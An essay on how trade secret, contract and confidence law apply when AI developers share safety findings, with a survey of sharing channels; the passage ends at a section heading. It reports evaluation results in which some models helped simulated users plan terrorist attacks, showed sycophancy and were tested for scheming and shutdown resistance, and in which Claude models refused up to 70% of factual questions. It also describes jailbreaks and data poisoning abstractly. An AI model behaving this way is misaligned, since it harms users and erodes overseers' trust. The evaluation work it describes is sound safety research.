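# Sharing AI safety research in confidence: trade secret protection and the incentives to share

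## What is confidential safety sharing, and what law protects it?

In confidential safety sharing, one AI developer tells another, under a promise of secrecy, what it has learned about how AI systems fail, how people can misuse them or how to make them safer. Any such result is a safety finding, including a test record or a remedy that did not work. The developers are mostly frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models and compete for the same customers. Several exchange findings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A developer that shares a finding gives a rival something that cost money to produce. Whether it keeps any legal right in the finding depends mainly on trade secret law, but also on contract and an older duty of confidence that judges developed.

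An invented case makes the rules easier to follow. Developer A discovers a family of prompts (the text that users type into a model) that defeats the safeguards of every leading model, its own included. Anyone who has the prompts can obtain help that the developers trained their models to refuse. After some weeks of work A holds four things:

- the flaw, meaning the prompts and the reason they work;
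- a detector, a program that recognises such prompts and stops them;
- three fixes that A tried and that failed;
- the records of its tests.

A is considering telling five competitors about the flaw in confidence, because their models have it too. It wants them to fix the flaw without leaking the prompts or selling A's detector as their own. It also wants to still be able to sue an outsider who steals the test records. No single legal right gives A all of this.

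### What counts as a trade secret

US trade secret law has two main texts, which are similarly worded. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is a federal law that relies on the definitions in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model law that most states have adopted. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes it with the drafters' comments.

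Under the federal definition, almost any business, scientific or technical information, including code and methods, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, splits the second condition in two, so jurors decide separately whether the information is actually secret and whether its secrecy gives it value. The split is helpful for safety findings, which can easily pass one test and fail the other. A's detector would be useful to every developer, but to pass the value test, A must gain something from its competitors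 not having it, such as customers who choose A's model because it is harder to abuse.

Information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is not generally known to people who could obtain economic value from it. The Uniform Act uses this test, and so has federal law since 2016, when Congress replaced a reference to "the public" in the federal definition. The Uniform Act's drafters give the example of a method of casting metal, which is not a trade secret if foundries know it, even if the general public does not. A's five competitors are in the same position as the foundries, and they make up a large part of the group whose ignorance gives the finding its legal protection.

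The same drafters intended the definition to cover negative know-how, the knowledge of what does not work, so A's three failed fixes could qualify. They also accepted that several independent developers can each hold rights in the same secret. If one of the five had already found the prompts and kept them secret, A could not stop that company from using its own discovery.

A claimant must also define the secret precisely enough for a court to test it, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US case law. "Our research on unsafe prompts" would hardly be precise enough. A dated file with the detector's code and a description of how it works would be much better. The federal definition of "owner" includes a person who holds a licence in the secret. Depending on the terms, A's permission for a competitor to use the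 detector might therefore allow that competitor to sue a later thief in its own right.

The position abroad is similar. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) notes that the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) gave the member states their first common definition of a trade secret. Under the directive, the information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS Agreement, the world trade treaty on intellectual property, sets the same three conditions in almost the same words. It obliges member states to provide protection, but A would not normally sue a competitor under the treaty itself.

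### What counts as misappropriation

As the owner of a trade secret, A can sue only someone who has misappropriated it, not everyone who has the information. Under the United States Code, misappropriation can happen in two ways.

One form of misappropriation is acquiring a secret by means that the person knows, or has reason to know, are improper. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking or inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy. They do not include independent discovery or reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how it functions. An intruder who copies the test records from A's servers is liable at that moment, before using them.

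The other is disclosure or use without the owner's consent, which is the form that matters for sharing. The five competitors would receive the finding from A itself, so they would not have acquired it improperly. They could be liable only for what they later did with it, and only if they knew, or had reason to know, that they had received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. If A never established such a duty, it has no trade secret claim against them.

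Suppose A does establish it, and tells competitor B that the detector is for protecting B's own models. If B installs it there, A has consented to that use, so there is no misappropriation. If B then sells the detector to banks as a security product, it goes beyond the agreed purpose, which is the ordinary kind of violation. The case is harder if B abandons work on the same three fixes that A found useless. The American Law Institute counts reliance on a secret to assist or speed up research as a "use" of it, so B may well have misused A's knowledge if the agreed purpose did not cover this. That would be hard to prove, because courts can infer use from a close likeness between two products, but an experiment that B never ran leaves no product to compare.

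The statute also covers people A never dealt with. If an engineer at B passes the prompts to company C, C is liable if it uses them after it knows, or has reason to know, that they reached it through a breach of duty. C is not liable for what it did before that point, and a court may limit the remedy if C had already invested in good faith. Someone who receives a secret by accident may not use or disclose it after realising the mistake, provided they realise it before materially changing position.

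A cannot assume that trade secret law would stop B's engineer from publishing the flaw to warn users. The American Law Institute describes liability for disclosure without a commercial motive as unclear, and considers courts likely to recognise a privilege to disclose information that concerns public health or safety. The result would depend on how the engineer learned of the flaw and why the engineer disclosed it.

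If A has a claim, the United States Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* lets it sue in federal court, as long as the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The court can order the defendant to stop. It can also award A its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead, and add up to twice that sum if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. A must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. A can also seek remedies under state law. None of these remedies would make the prompts secret again after a leak, and damages are hard to calculate because the value of a secret destroyed by publication is often speculative.

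### Contract and the duty of confidence

A confidentiality agreement is the clearest way to create the duty that a trade secret claim depends on. It also lets A sue B for breach of contract as well as misappropriation in the same dispute. The Uniform Act leaves contractual remedies in place because it deals with duties imposed by law, not those people choose to accept by contract.

The contract claim is often simpler. A must show what B promised and what B did, but in principle need not prove that each failed fix had independent economic value. The parties can also settle details the statutes don't cover, such as which employees may see the prompts and when B must delete them. However, courts apply the ordinary rules against agreements in restraint of trade to these contracts. If the parties label a document "trade secret", the label is useful evidence, but B can normally still argue in court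 that the information was already in the public domain.

The larger weakness is that a contract binds only the parties to it. Company C signed nothing, so A has to rely on trade secret law against C and prove all the elements it could skip in a contract claim.

Judges can also impose a duty of confidence where there is no contract. The leading English decision is the Chancery Division's *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969). Coco had designed a moped engine and gave a manufacturer drawings and information while the two discussed producing it. The talks collapsed before they agreed terms, the manufacturer brought out its own moped, and Coco sued. The judge, Megarry J, held that a claim without a contract normally has three elements: the information must be confidential in nature, the claimant must have passed it on in circumstances that imply an obligation of confidence, and the recipient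 must have used it without authority to the claimant's detriment. He left open whether detriment is always necessary.

His test for the second element was whether a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that the information was given in confidence. He added that when one business gives another commercially valuable information for a common purpose, a recipient who denies the obligation has a heavy burden. A call in which A explains the flaw to five security teams, so that each can repair its own model, fits this description well. No duty attaches to information "blurted out in public", such as a remark at a public conference. The law firm Farrer & Co reports in *Information Matters* that the highest UK courts have endorsed the decision and that courts in Australia and Canada have followed it.

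English law thus gives A a claim that, unlike one under the US statutes, does not require proof of independent economic value. The remedy may be weaker, however. Megarry J was inclined to think that in commercial cases the duty is essentially a duty not to use the information without paying for it. If so, A might receive money but no order that the recipient stop using the information.

US courts also recognise duties of confidence without a signed agreement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (First) of Torts* (1939) listed breach of confidence among the grounds of liability for using another's secret. In a 1985 case cited in *No NDA, No Trade Secret*, by the law firm Alto Litigation, a California court described the obligation as one that the law creates for reasons of justice where no contract exists. Hartzog, a legal scholar, found that US courts weigh numerous factors in claims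 of implied confidentiality and have never organised them into a settled list, so it is difficult to know in advance when a court will find a duty. In states that adopted the Uniform Act, Section 7 displaces other non-contractual civil claims for misappropriation of a trade secret. The duty therefore matters mainly as part of the Act's definition of misappropriation, and A must still show that it had a trade secret. An unwritten understanding thus gives a US developer much weaker protection than a signed agreement.

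### Why patents and copyright rarely help

Unlike a trade secret, a patent lets its holder exclude even a competitor that made the same invention independently. But to patent the detector, A would have to publish a description of how to make and use it, and attackers could use a good description to learn what the detector looks for and how to evade it. Once the patent issues, trade secret protection for the published matter ends, and it does not return if a court later finds the patent invalid.

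The International Trademark Association's *Trade Secret Confidentiality Using Artificial Intelligence and AI Tools* (2025) also observes that digital invention often moves too fast for patenting to be worthwhile, and that algorithms are difficult to patent in most jurisdictions and training data very difficult. A's competitors need the detector now, and the prompts and failed fixes are unlikely to be patentable anyway.

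Copyright is free and arises when A writes the work, even if A never publishes it. It would cover the detector's code and the wording of the test reports. But under Article 9(2) of TRIPS, reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*, copyright protects only expression, not ideas, procedures or methods of operation as such. B would need A's permission to copy the code, but it could read A's explanation and write its own detector on the same principle without infringing A's copyright.

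### One competitor, a closed group or the public

The legal position also changes with the number of people whom A tells.

If A tells only B, under a written agreement, there is little risk to A's rights. According to the American Law Institute, confidential disclosure does not destroy a trade secret so long as the information remains secret from others to whom it has potential value, and here four competitors still do not know it. Even if B makes no promise, the trade secret may survive if B in fact keeps the information to itself, though A would then be relying on B's discretion.

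If A tells all five, it can bind each of them by contract, and its claims for breach are as strong as before. Trade secret protection is less certain, because there may be few others who could profit from the finding. Protection could depend on whether smaller developers and sellers of security software count among those others. It matters most when someone outside the agreement obtains the prompts, because A has no contract with that person to enforce.

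If A publishes the finding, it is no longer secret and A loses trade secret protection for it. Anyone may then use what A has disclosed, subject to copyright in the text and code and to any patent. But A can treat its four items differently. It could announce publicly that the flaw exists, give the prompts and the failed fixes to the group of five, and license the detector to B alone. A court would then have to examine the secrecy of each item separately.

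## How do AI developers share safety findings now?

AI developers share safety findings with individual competitors, closed groups and the public. Some also let outside evaluators examine their models and safety work. The most formal of these arrangements is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the AI industry supports.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

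The Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. At first it dealt with individual publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, the Forum helped alert researchers at other member firms. It did the same with OpenAI's threat reports.

In March 2025 it announced something more permanent. All its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and so far only they receive what the others share. The agreement covers three categories of information:

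- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who the attackers may be and how they operate;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

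A's prompts clearly belong in the first category. The detector and the failed fixes are harder to place, because the three categories describe dangers rather than remedies. However, the information only has to relate to one of the categories, and a jailbreak detector plausibly does. Members seem to read the rule this way, since the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things they have shared.

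Members may use what they receive only for certain purposes. An issue brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sets out nine:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build up intelligence on attackers, solely for safety and security |
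| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that identify and reduce safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance safety research and enable independent evaluations of capability and safety |
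| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures directly related to safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in the recipient's own systems |

Under this list, B could use A's detector to protect its own models but could not sell it to banks. Other cases are less clear. "Safety research" is the broadest entry and, unlike most of the others, has no express limit, so B could probably study A's failed fixes and drop its own plans to try them. B could also turn A's prompts into training data, which the second entry allows. The finding would then have influenced a commercial model, and B could not simply return it if the two companies had a dispute.

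Limits on how recipients may use a report also do little to control what they learn from it. If A reports that its newest model can find and exploit software flaws without help, its competitors learn how advanced the model is. The limits forbid them from using the report to plan their products, but a breach would be hard to prove. Whether such limits are enough for trade secret law is a separate question that also depends on A's other precautions.

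The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal and technical architecture allows candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and ensuring compliance with antitrust law. Outsiders cannot check this, because the text of the agreement is not public. The published categories and uses do not tell A:

- who owns an improved detector that B builds from A's version;
- whether B must delete the material if it leaves the Forum;
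- which employees and contractors may see it;
- what A can claim if B breaks the rules, and in which court.

The agreement may well cover all of these. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's executive director called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), which suggests that it is separate from the ordinary terms of membership. "Voluntary" also suggests that a member may sign and still keep a particular finding to itself.

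The evidence on results comes from the Forum itself. In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The May brief goes a little further, claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items shared, identifies a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or states how long warnings took to arrive. The documents therefore indicate that members use the channel, but not how much it has improved safety.

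The Forum plans to open the scheme to non-members. The February update announced a pilot, starting with other frontier developers, and the May brief added that the Forum was exploring exchanges with governments. The Forum also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Each new participant would make a warning more useful, but would also be one more party that has to keep it secret.

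### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum for a more commercial purpose. According to people familiar with the matter, they were exchanging information to detect "adversarial distillation" that broke their terms of service, particularly by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities.

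Claw Times, a small site that relayed the Bloomberg story, reported that OpenAI confirmed its participation while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have not disclosed what they exchange or how many distillation attempts they have stopped as a result. They probably share signs of distillation, such as groups of linked accounts or unusual patterns of requests, but this is an inference from how such detection normally works.

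It is debatable whether this is safety sharing. The companies have an obvious financial interest, since US authorities estimate that unauthorized copying costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Meserole made the safety case to Congress, arguing that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if the copier releases it openly. The sharing could serve both purposes. The episode shows that competitors will cooperate when each of them is losing money to the same outsiders, which is a much easier case than A giving its rivals a detector that customers might have paid for.

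The legality of distillation and the antitrust limits on discussing it are both unsettled. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two developers can also share safety findings directly with each other. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models, and each published its results on 27 August. This is the best-documented exchange between competing developers, because both described what they did.

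Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already public. Each company ran its tests through the other's API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Neither company had to reveal a model's internal workings or give its rival the tests to run. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

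*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. In the most labour-intensive test, an AI agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, trying to draw out behaviour such as helping with crimes, flattering users or resisting shutdown. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and the researchers also reviewed results themselves.

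Anthropic's researchers found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", meaning none showed an extreme tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, and often a direct request was enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users too readily. The report's opening summary ranks o3 and o4-mini as equal to or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but in the detailed findings o4-mini did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse.

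OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3 in some tests, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, which avoided many false statements but made the models less useful. In tests for scheming, where a model might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

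These results don't reliably rank the models, and both companies warned against using them that way. Each company knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. Anthropic's conversation test, for instance, made models write out their use of software tools as ordinary text, a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of all conversations, and Bowman and colleagues said their own set-up was almost certainly the cause.

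The exercise achieved less as an exchange of findings than its publicity might suggest. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests mostly pointed to weaknesses OpenAI was already working on, though some scenarios were unfamiliar. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its tests. The companies swapped results before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings, so each had some private warning. But the models had been in public use for some time, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared.

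TechBriefly reported that Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's API access because it believed OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests. Even so, a developer that opens its model to a rival for safety testing also gives that rival a chance to study the product, and has to rely on its contract terms to limit the rival to safety testing.

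OpenAI found the tests in the 2025 exercise fairly easy to run but wanted more standardised tools. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because it takes so much organising, and thought that publishing test materials could reach more developers. In September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would catch problems earlier, but it would also show rivals an unreleased product, which the 2025 exercise avoided.

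### The talks of September 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 15 September 2026 that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson dated the discussions to July, when DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to work together, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Some are less confident about the competition law.

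The public statements describe a plan for a new institution and deal more with common standards than with particular findings. No company has said that it gave the others a jailbreak, a test record or a remedy during the talks, though all three could use the Forum for that and may have done so.

The safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US securities firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to 李's summary of the reported plans, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before a model's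 release, write rules for how developers report safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or who could join. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by mid-November 2026.

SAFA could become a second route for sharing safety findings if it writes rules for incident reports. Much would depend on who receives the reports. A report sent only to SAFA's staff would not help B repair its model, while one sent to all members would raise the same questions about ownership and permitted use as the Forum's agreement.

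Some other developers are wary of coordinating on safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

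A few days later, on 29 September, Meta did join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in a voluntary White House accord. The signatories "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices for safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. This is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pass on a working jailbreak. The accord includes xAI, which is not a member of the Forum, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are.

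### Outside evaluators

A developer can show its work to an evaluator without telling its competitors anything. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. They would examine how it evaluates and manages risks, each with a different focus.

The four assessors have narrower access to OpenAI than some researchers expected after Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any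 employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These restrictions help OpenAI protect its secrets, but they also limit what an assessor can find, because employees often know about a problem before it reaches a formal document. An assessor that learns of a flaw at OpenAI can warn Anthropic only if its terms with OpenAI allow it. The programme's stated purpose is to give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk, not to pass fixes between competitors.

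Governments can be evaluators too. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. In November 2026 that centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A developer can still tell the centre about a flaw, but while the centre publishes nothing, other developers will not learn of the flaw from its reports.

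### How the channels compare

Finally, developers can publish their findings. Anthropic has released several of its safety tests for anyone to use, and companies regularly publish reports on their models. But Bowman and colleagues observe that companies do a significant share of the work on testing AI models' behaviour internally, and either do not publish it or publish it after a long delay.

The channels differ in how quickly a finding arrives, how many developers it reaches and what the original developer can do about its later use.

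| Channel | Speed | Reach | Control over later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Potentially within hours if the terms already exist; a joint exercise takes months to arrange and complete | Usually one competitor | Strong: the two companies set the terms and can end access |
| Intermediary, such as the Forum | Potentially quick, since members have agreed the terms in advance; no published figures | All members, currently six companies | Moderate: nine permitted uses, but unknown means of enforcement |
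| Outside evaluator | Slower, because the evaluator must first obtain access and investigate | The evaluator, and others only if its terms allow | Strong over the evaluator; competitors may learn nothing |
| Open publication | Immediate once published, though often after a long delay | Everyone, including attackers | Very little beyond copyright and any patent |

For A's prompts, the Forum looks like the best of these channels because it reaches several developers at once without giving the prompts to attackers. But the flaw affects every leading model, and the Forum has only six members. If the model from xAI, which isn't a member, has the same flaw, users who want forbidden help can use that model instead. A would have to contact xAI separately, under a new confidentiality agreement, or wait for the Forum to admit xAI.

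Publication is a better choice for A's general testing methods, provided they do not reveal the prompts. Other developers could then run the tests on their own models without A's help, which is why Anthropic considers open release easier to scale than joint exercises.

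## Which safety findings can be trade secrets?

Before A decides whom to tell, it needs to know which of its four items trade secret law would protect. All four pass the first test, subject matter, because the federal definition is broad. A doesn't need to have used the information. The first Restatement protected only information that a business used continuously, which would have excluded a fix that A tried once and abandoned. The Uniform Act's drafters dropped that requirement, according to their comments in the text published by WIPO.

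The difficult test is independent economic value, the value that information has because competitors lack it.

### How much value a court expects

The value need not be large. In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Sprankling calls the test relatively easy to meet, since the advantage only has to be more than trivial. He also cites an Iowa Supreme Court definition, which covers information that would be useful to a competitor and would take money, time and effort to duplicate.

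Some courts have hardly applied the test. They reason that a company would not pay to guard worthless information, so its precautions show that the information has value. In *Abandoning Trade Secrets*, Hrdy and Lemley (2021) criticised courts for accepting weak inferences and hypothetical value in place of evidence. *For What It's Worth* (2023), by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that this is changing and advises claimants to be ready to prove value.

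The kind of value matters more for safety findings. Dickinson (2026), in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, argues that courts have drifted into asking whether information is valuable in the abstract, or how much it cost to develop. He says they should instead ask whether the holder has an economic advantage because competitors who could use the information do not have it. A should therefore ask, for each of its items, what it would lose in the market if competitors learned that item.

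### The detector

A would lose a good deal if its competitors had the detector. Suppose A's old filter refused 3% of harmless requests, and the detector refuses 1% and costs half as much to run. Customers get a more useful model, and A pays less to provide it. Competitors must either develop something similar or keep offering a worse product. The detector's safety purpose does not weaken A's claim to trade secret protection.

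In Dickinson's view, the word "independent" should not lead courts to ask whether information is useful on its own. He would therefore reject a defendant's objection that the detector has no "independent" value because it does nothing without a model to protect. A better defence would be that every competitor already has a detector that works as well, because the secret would then give A no advantage, however much A had spent on it.

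### The flaw

The flaw is harder to protect because it exists in everyone's models and A cannot sell it. If A has repaired its own model and its competitors have not repaired theirs, A gains from their ignorance. But customers are unlikely to pay more for resistance to an attack they have never heard of, so A would have to show that the repair won business in some other way, perhaps by lowering the overall rate of abuse. If A has no working fix, its only advantage is a head start in looking for one. That may be enough if A can show what the head start is worth, because the statute includes potential value.

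A could also argue that the prompts are valuable because attackers lack them. The statute refers to other people who can obtain economic value from the information, and does not require them to be competitors. Someone who sells access to unrestricted models could profit from the prompts, and A avoids the cost of dealing with the abuse while such people lack them. The definition, read literally, seems to cover this. Dickinson's version of the test would not, because it considers only competitors, and a court that agreed with him would probably reject the argument.

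A should therefore not rely on trade secret law alone for the flaw, and should also bind the recipients by contract.

### The failed fixes

The basis for protecting negative know-how is a comment to the Uniform Act. Neither the Act's text nor the federal definition mentions it. The drafters wrote that the results of "lengthy and expensive research" proving that a process will not work could be very valuable to a competitor. They also cited *Telex v. IBM*, a 1975 federal appeal decision that held a company liable for the development costs it saved on a product that never reached the market. A competitor could therefore owe A money for research it avoided, even if it sold nothing as a result.

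Lawyers disagree about how settled the law on negative trade secrets is. The law firm Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) describes a development "from exclusion to recognition". Mar and Pardini, in *Protecting "What Not to Do" as a Negative Trade Secret* (2022), write that such secrets are generally protectable in California but that courts have difficulty distinguishing them from an employee's experience. The lawyer Maxwell Pritt calls the law unclear and recalls that the judge in *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving car technology, asked whether engineers had to get lobotomies before their next job.

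According to Giri, Pastor and Freed in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes*, the economic value of a failure is the time and money that others save by avoiding it. Suppose each of A's three failed fixes took four engineers three weeks, or 36 engineer-weeks in total. A competitor saves all of that only if it would otherwise have tried all three. If the chance that it would have tried each one was one in three, the expected saving is 12 engineer-weeks. The saving may be even lower, because a fix that failed on A's model might work on a competitor's.

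Several scholars think the law should not protect negative know-how at all. Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, draws on earlier work by Charles Graves and Amir Khoury to set out three criticisms:

- It discourages employees from changing jobs, because a former employer can sue them for what they know about its failures.
- It turns an engineer's general experience, much of which consists of past mistakes, into the employer's property.
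- It does not serve the purpose of trade secret law, which is partly to encourage innovation, if innovation depends on people moving between companies with what they have learned.

The critics also find it hard to say what "using" a failure means. Taken to its extreme, the rule would require an engineer to repeat every old mistake, at the same cost and over the same period, to prove that she had given her new employer no head start. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) gives the counterargument that knowledge of failures would let a competitor catch up without the first company's effort, investment and risk.

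The critics' case is strongest for employees who change jobs and weaker for an exchange between companies. If A sends B a written file on the three fixes, B knows what it has received and has agreed to use the file only for a stated purpose. B can keep that promise without ending anyone's career. It is still hard to decide what counts as use, since B's engineers cannot forget the file when they plan their next experiment. Ferzacca himself would leave the law unchanged and have competitors share their failures under a contract, with a central body running the scheme.

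### The test records

A's test records show which prompts worked, how often and on which versions of its model. They may be sensitive in large part because they are embarrassing. If they show that the model helped with 40% of harmful requests, A could lose customers by publishing them, but because of the bad publicity rather than because a competitor had learned how to build something.

It is unclear whether such reputational value counts. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, report Camilla Hrdy's view that only competitive market value should count. They doubt that courts could reliably apply this distinction, because the same information can help competitors and damage its holder's reputation. They discuss *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), in which Microsoft claimed its employee diversity data as trade secrets. The court found the argument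 "very persuasive" for the company's diversity strategies and "less persuasive" for the raw figures.

By analogy, A's plan for testing its models probably has a stronger claim to protection than the failure rates alone. Scores for an unreleased model may also qualify, since they could show competitors how soon A will be ready to launch. But Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that some newer kinds of secrecy claim involve information that is not a trade secret. A bare record of failure could well be an example.

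The collection may have value even where individual entries do not. IPWatchdog (2023) describes *Allstate v. Fougere*, in which a federal appeals court protected spreadsheets on thousands of customers. Some of the data was available elsewhere, but duplicating the whole collection would have been "immensely difficult". A set of 50,000 test conversations, each graded by an expert, resembles those spreadsheets. But South Dakota's highest court refused to protect a combination that people with general skills in the field could compile themselves. If A only ran published tests on a public model, its records look more like that combination.

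### Does preventing harm count as economic value?

One objection would exclude most safety findings from protection, including some with obvious practical importance. It runs as follows:

1. A safety finding is valuable because it prevents harm.
2. It prevents at least as much harm when competitors know it too.
3. The statute protects only value that comes from others not knowing.
4. The value of a safety finding is therefore not the kind that the statute protects.

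The third premise is sound because it follows from the wording of the statute. The EU directive sets the same condition, and Chinese law also refers to "commercial value", as Hrdy (2023) notes in *Independent Economic Value*. A law review article, *Secrecy and Access*, likewise describes trade secret law as concerned with research incentives and commercial ethics, leaving environmental, health and safety risks to other laws.

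The second premise is mostly right. Repairing five models prevents more misuse than repairing one, although each additional recipient makes the prompts more likely to leak.

The argument's first premise is wrong because a finding can also have another kind of value. Buccafusco and colleagues distinguish the value of information to society from its private value to the holder, and argue that the tests in trade secret law measure only private value. The harm that a finding prevents therefore doesn't affect whether it qualifies for protection. A's detector prevents misuse, but it also improves the product. Knowing which fixes failed can save a competitor research costs. A testing method can speed up a release. If A can answer a safety question in two weeks and its competitors need two months, A may be able to start selling its next model about six weeks before they do.

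The objection succeeds where a finding is useful only for preventing harm. A warning about a flaw that anyone can repair in an hour comes close to this, as does a record showing only that a model failed. Trade secret law therefore gives the strongest protection to the findings that A has most commercial reason to withhold, while the findings it protects least are often ones that A could share without losing many sales.

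### Describing the secret in court

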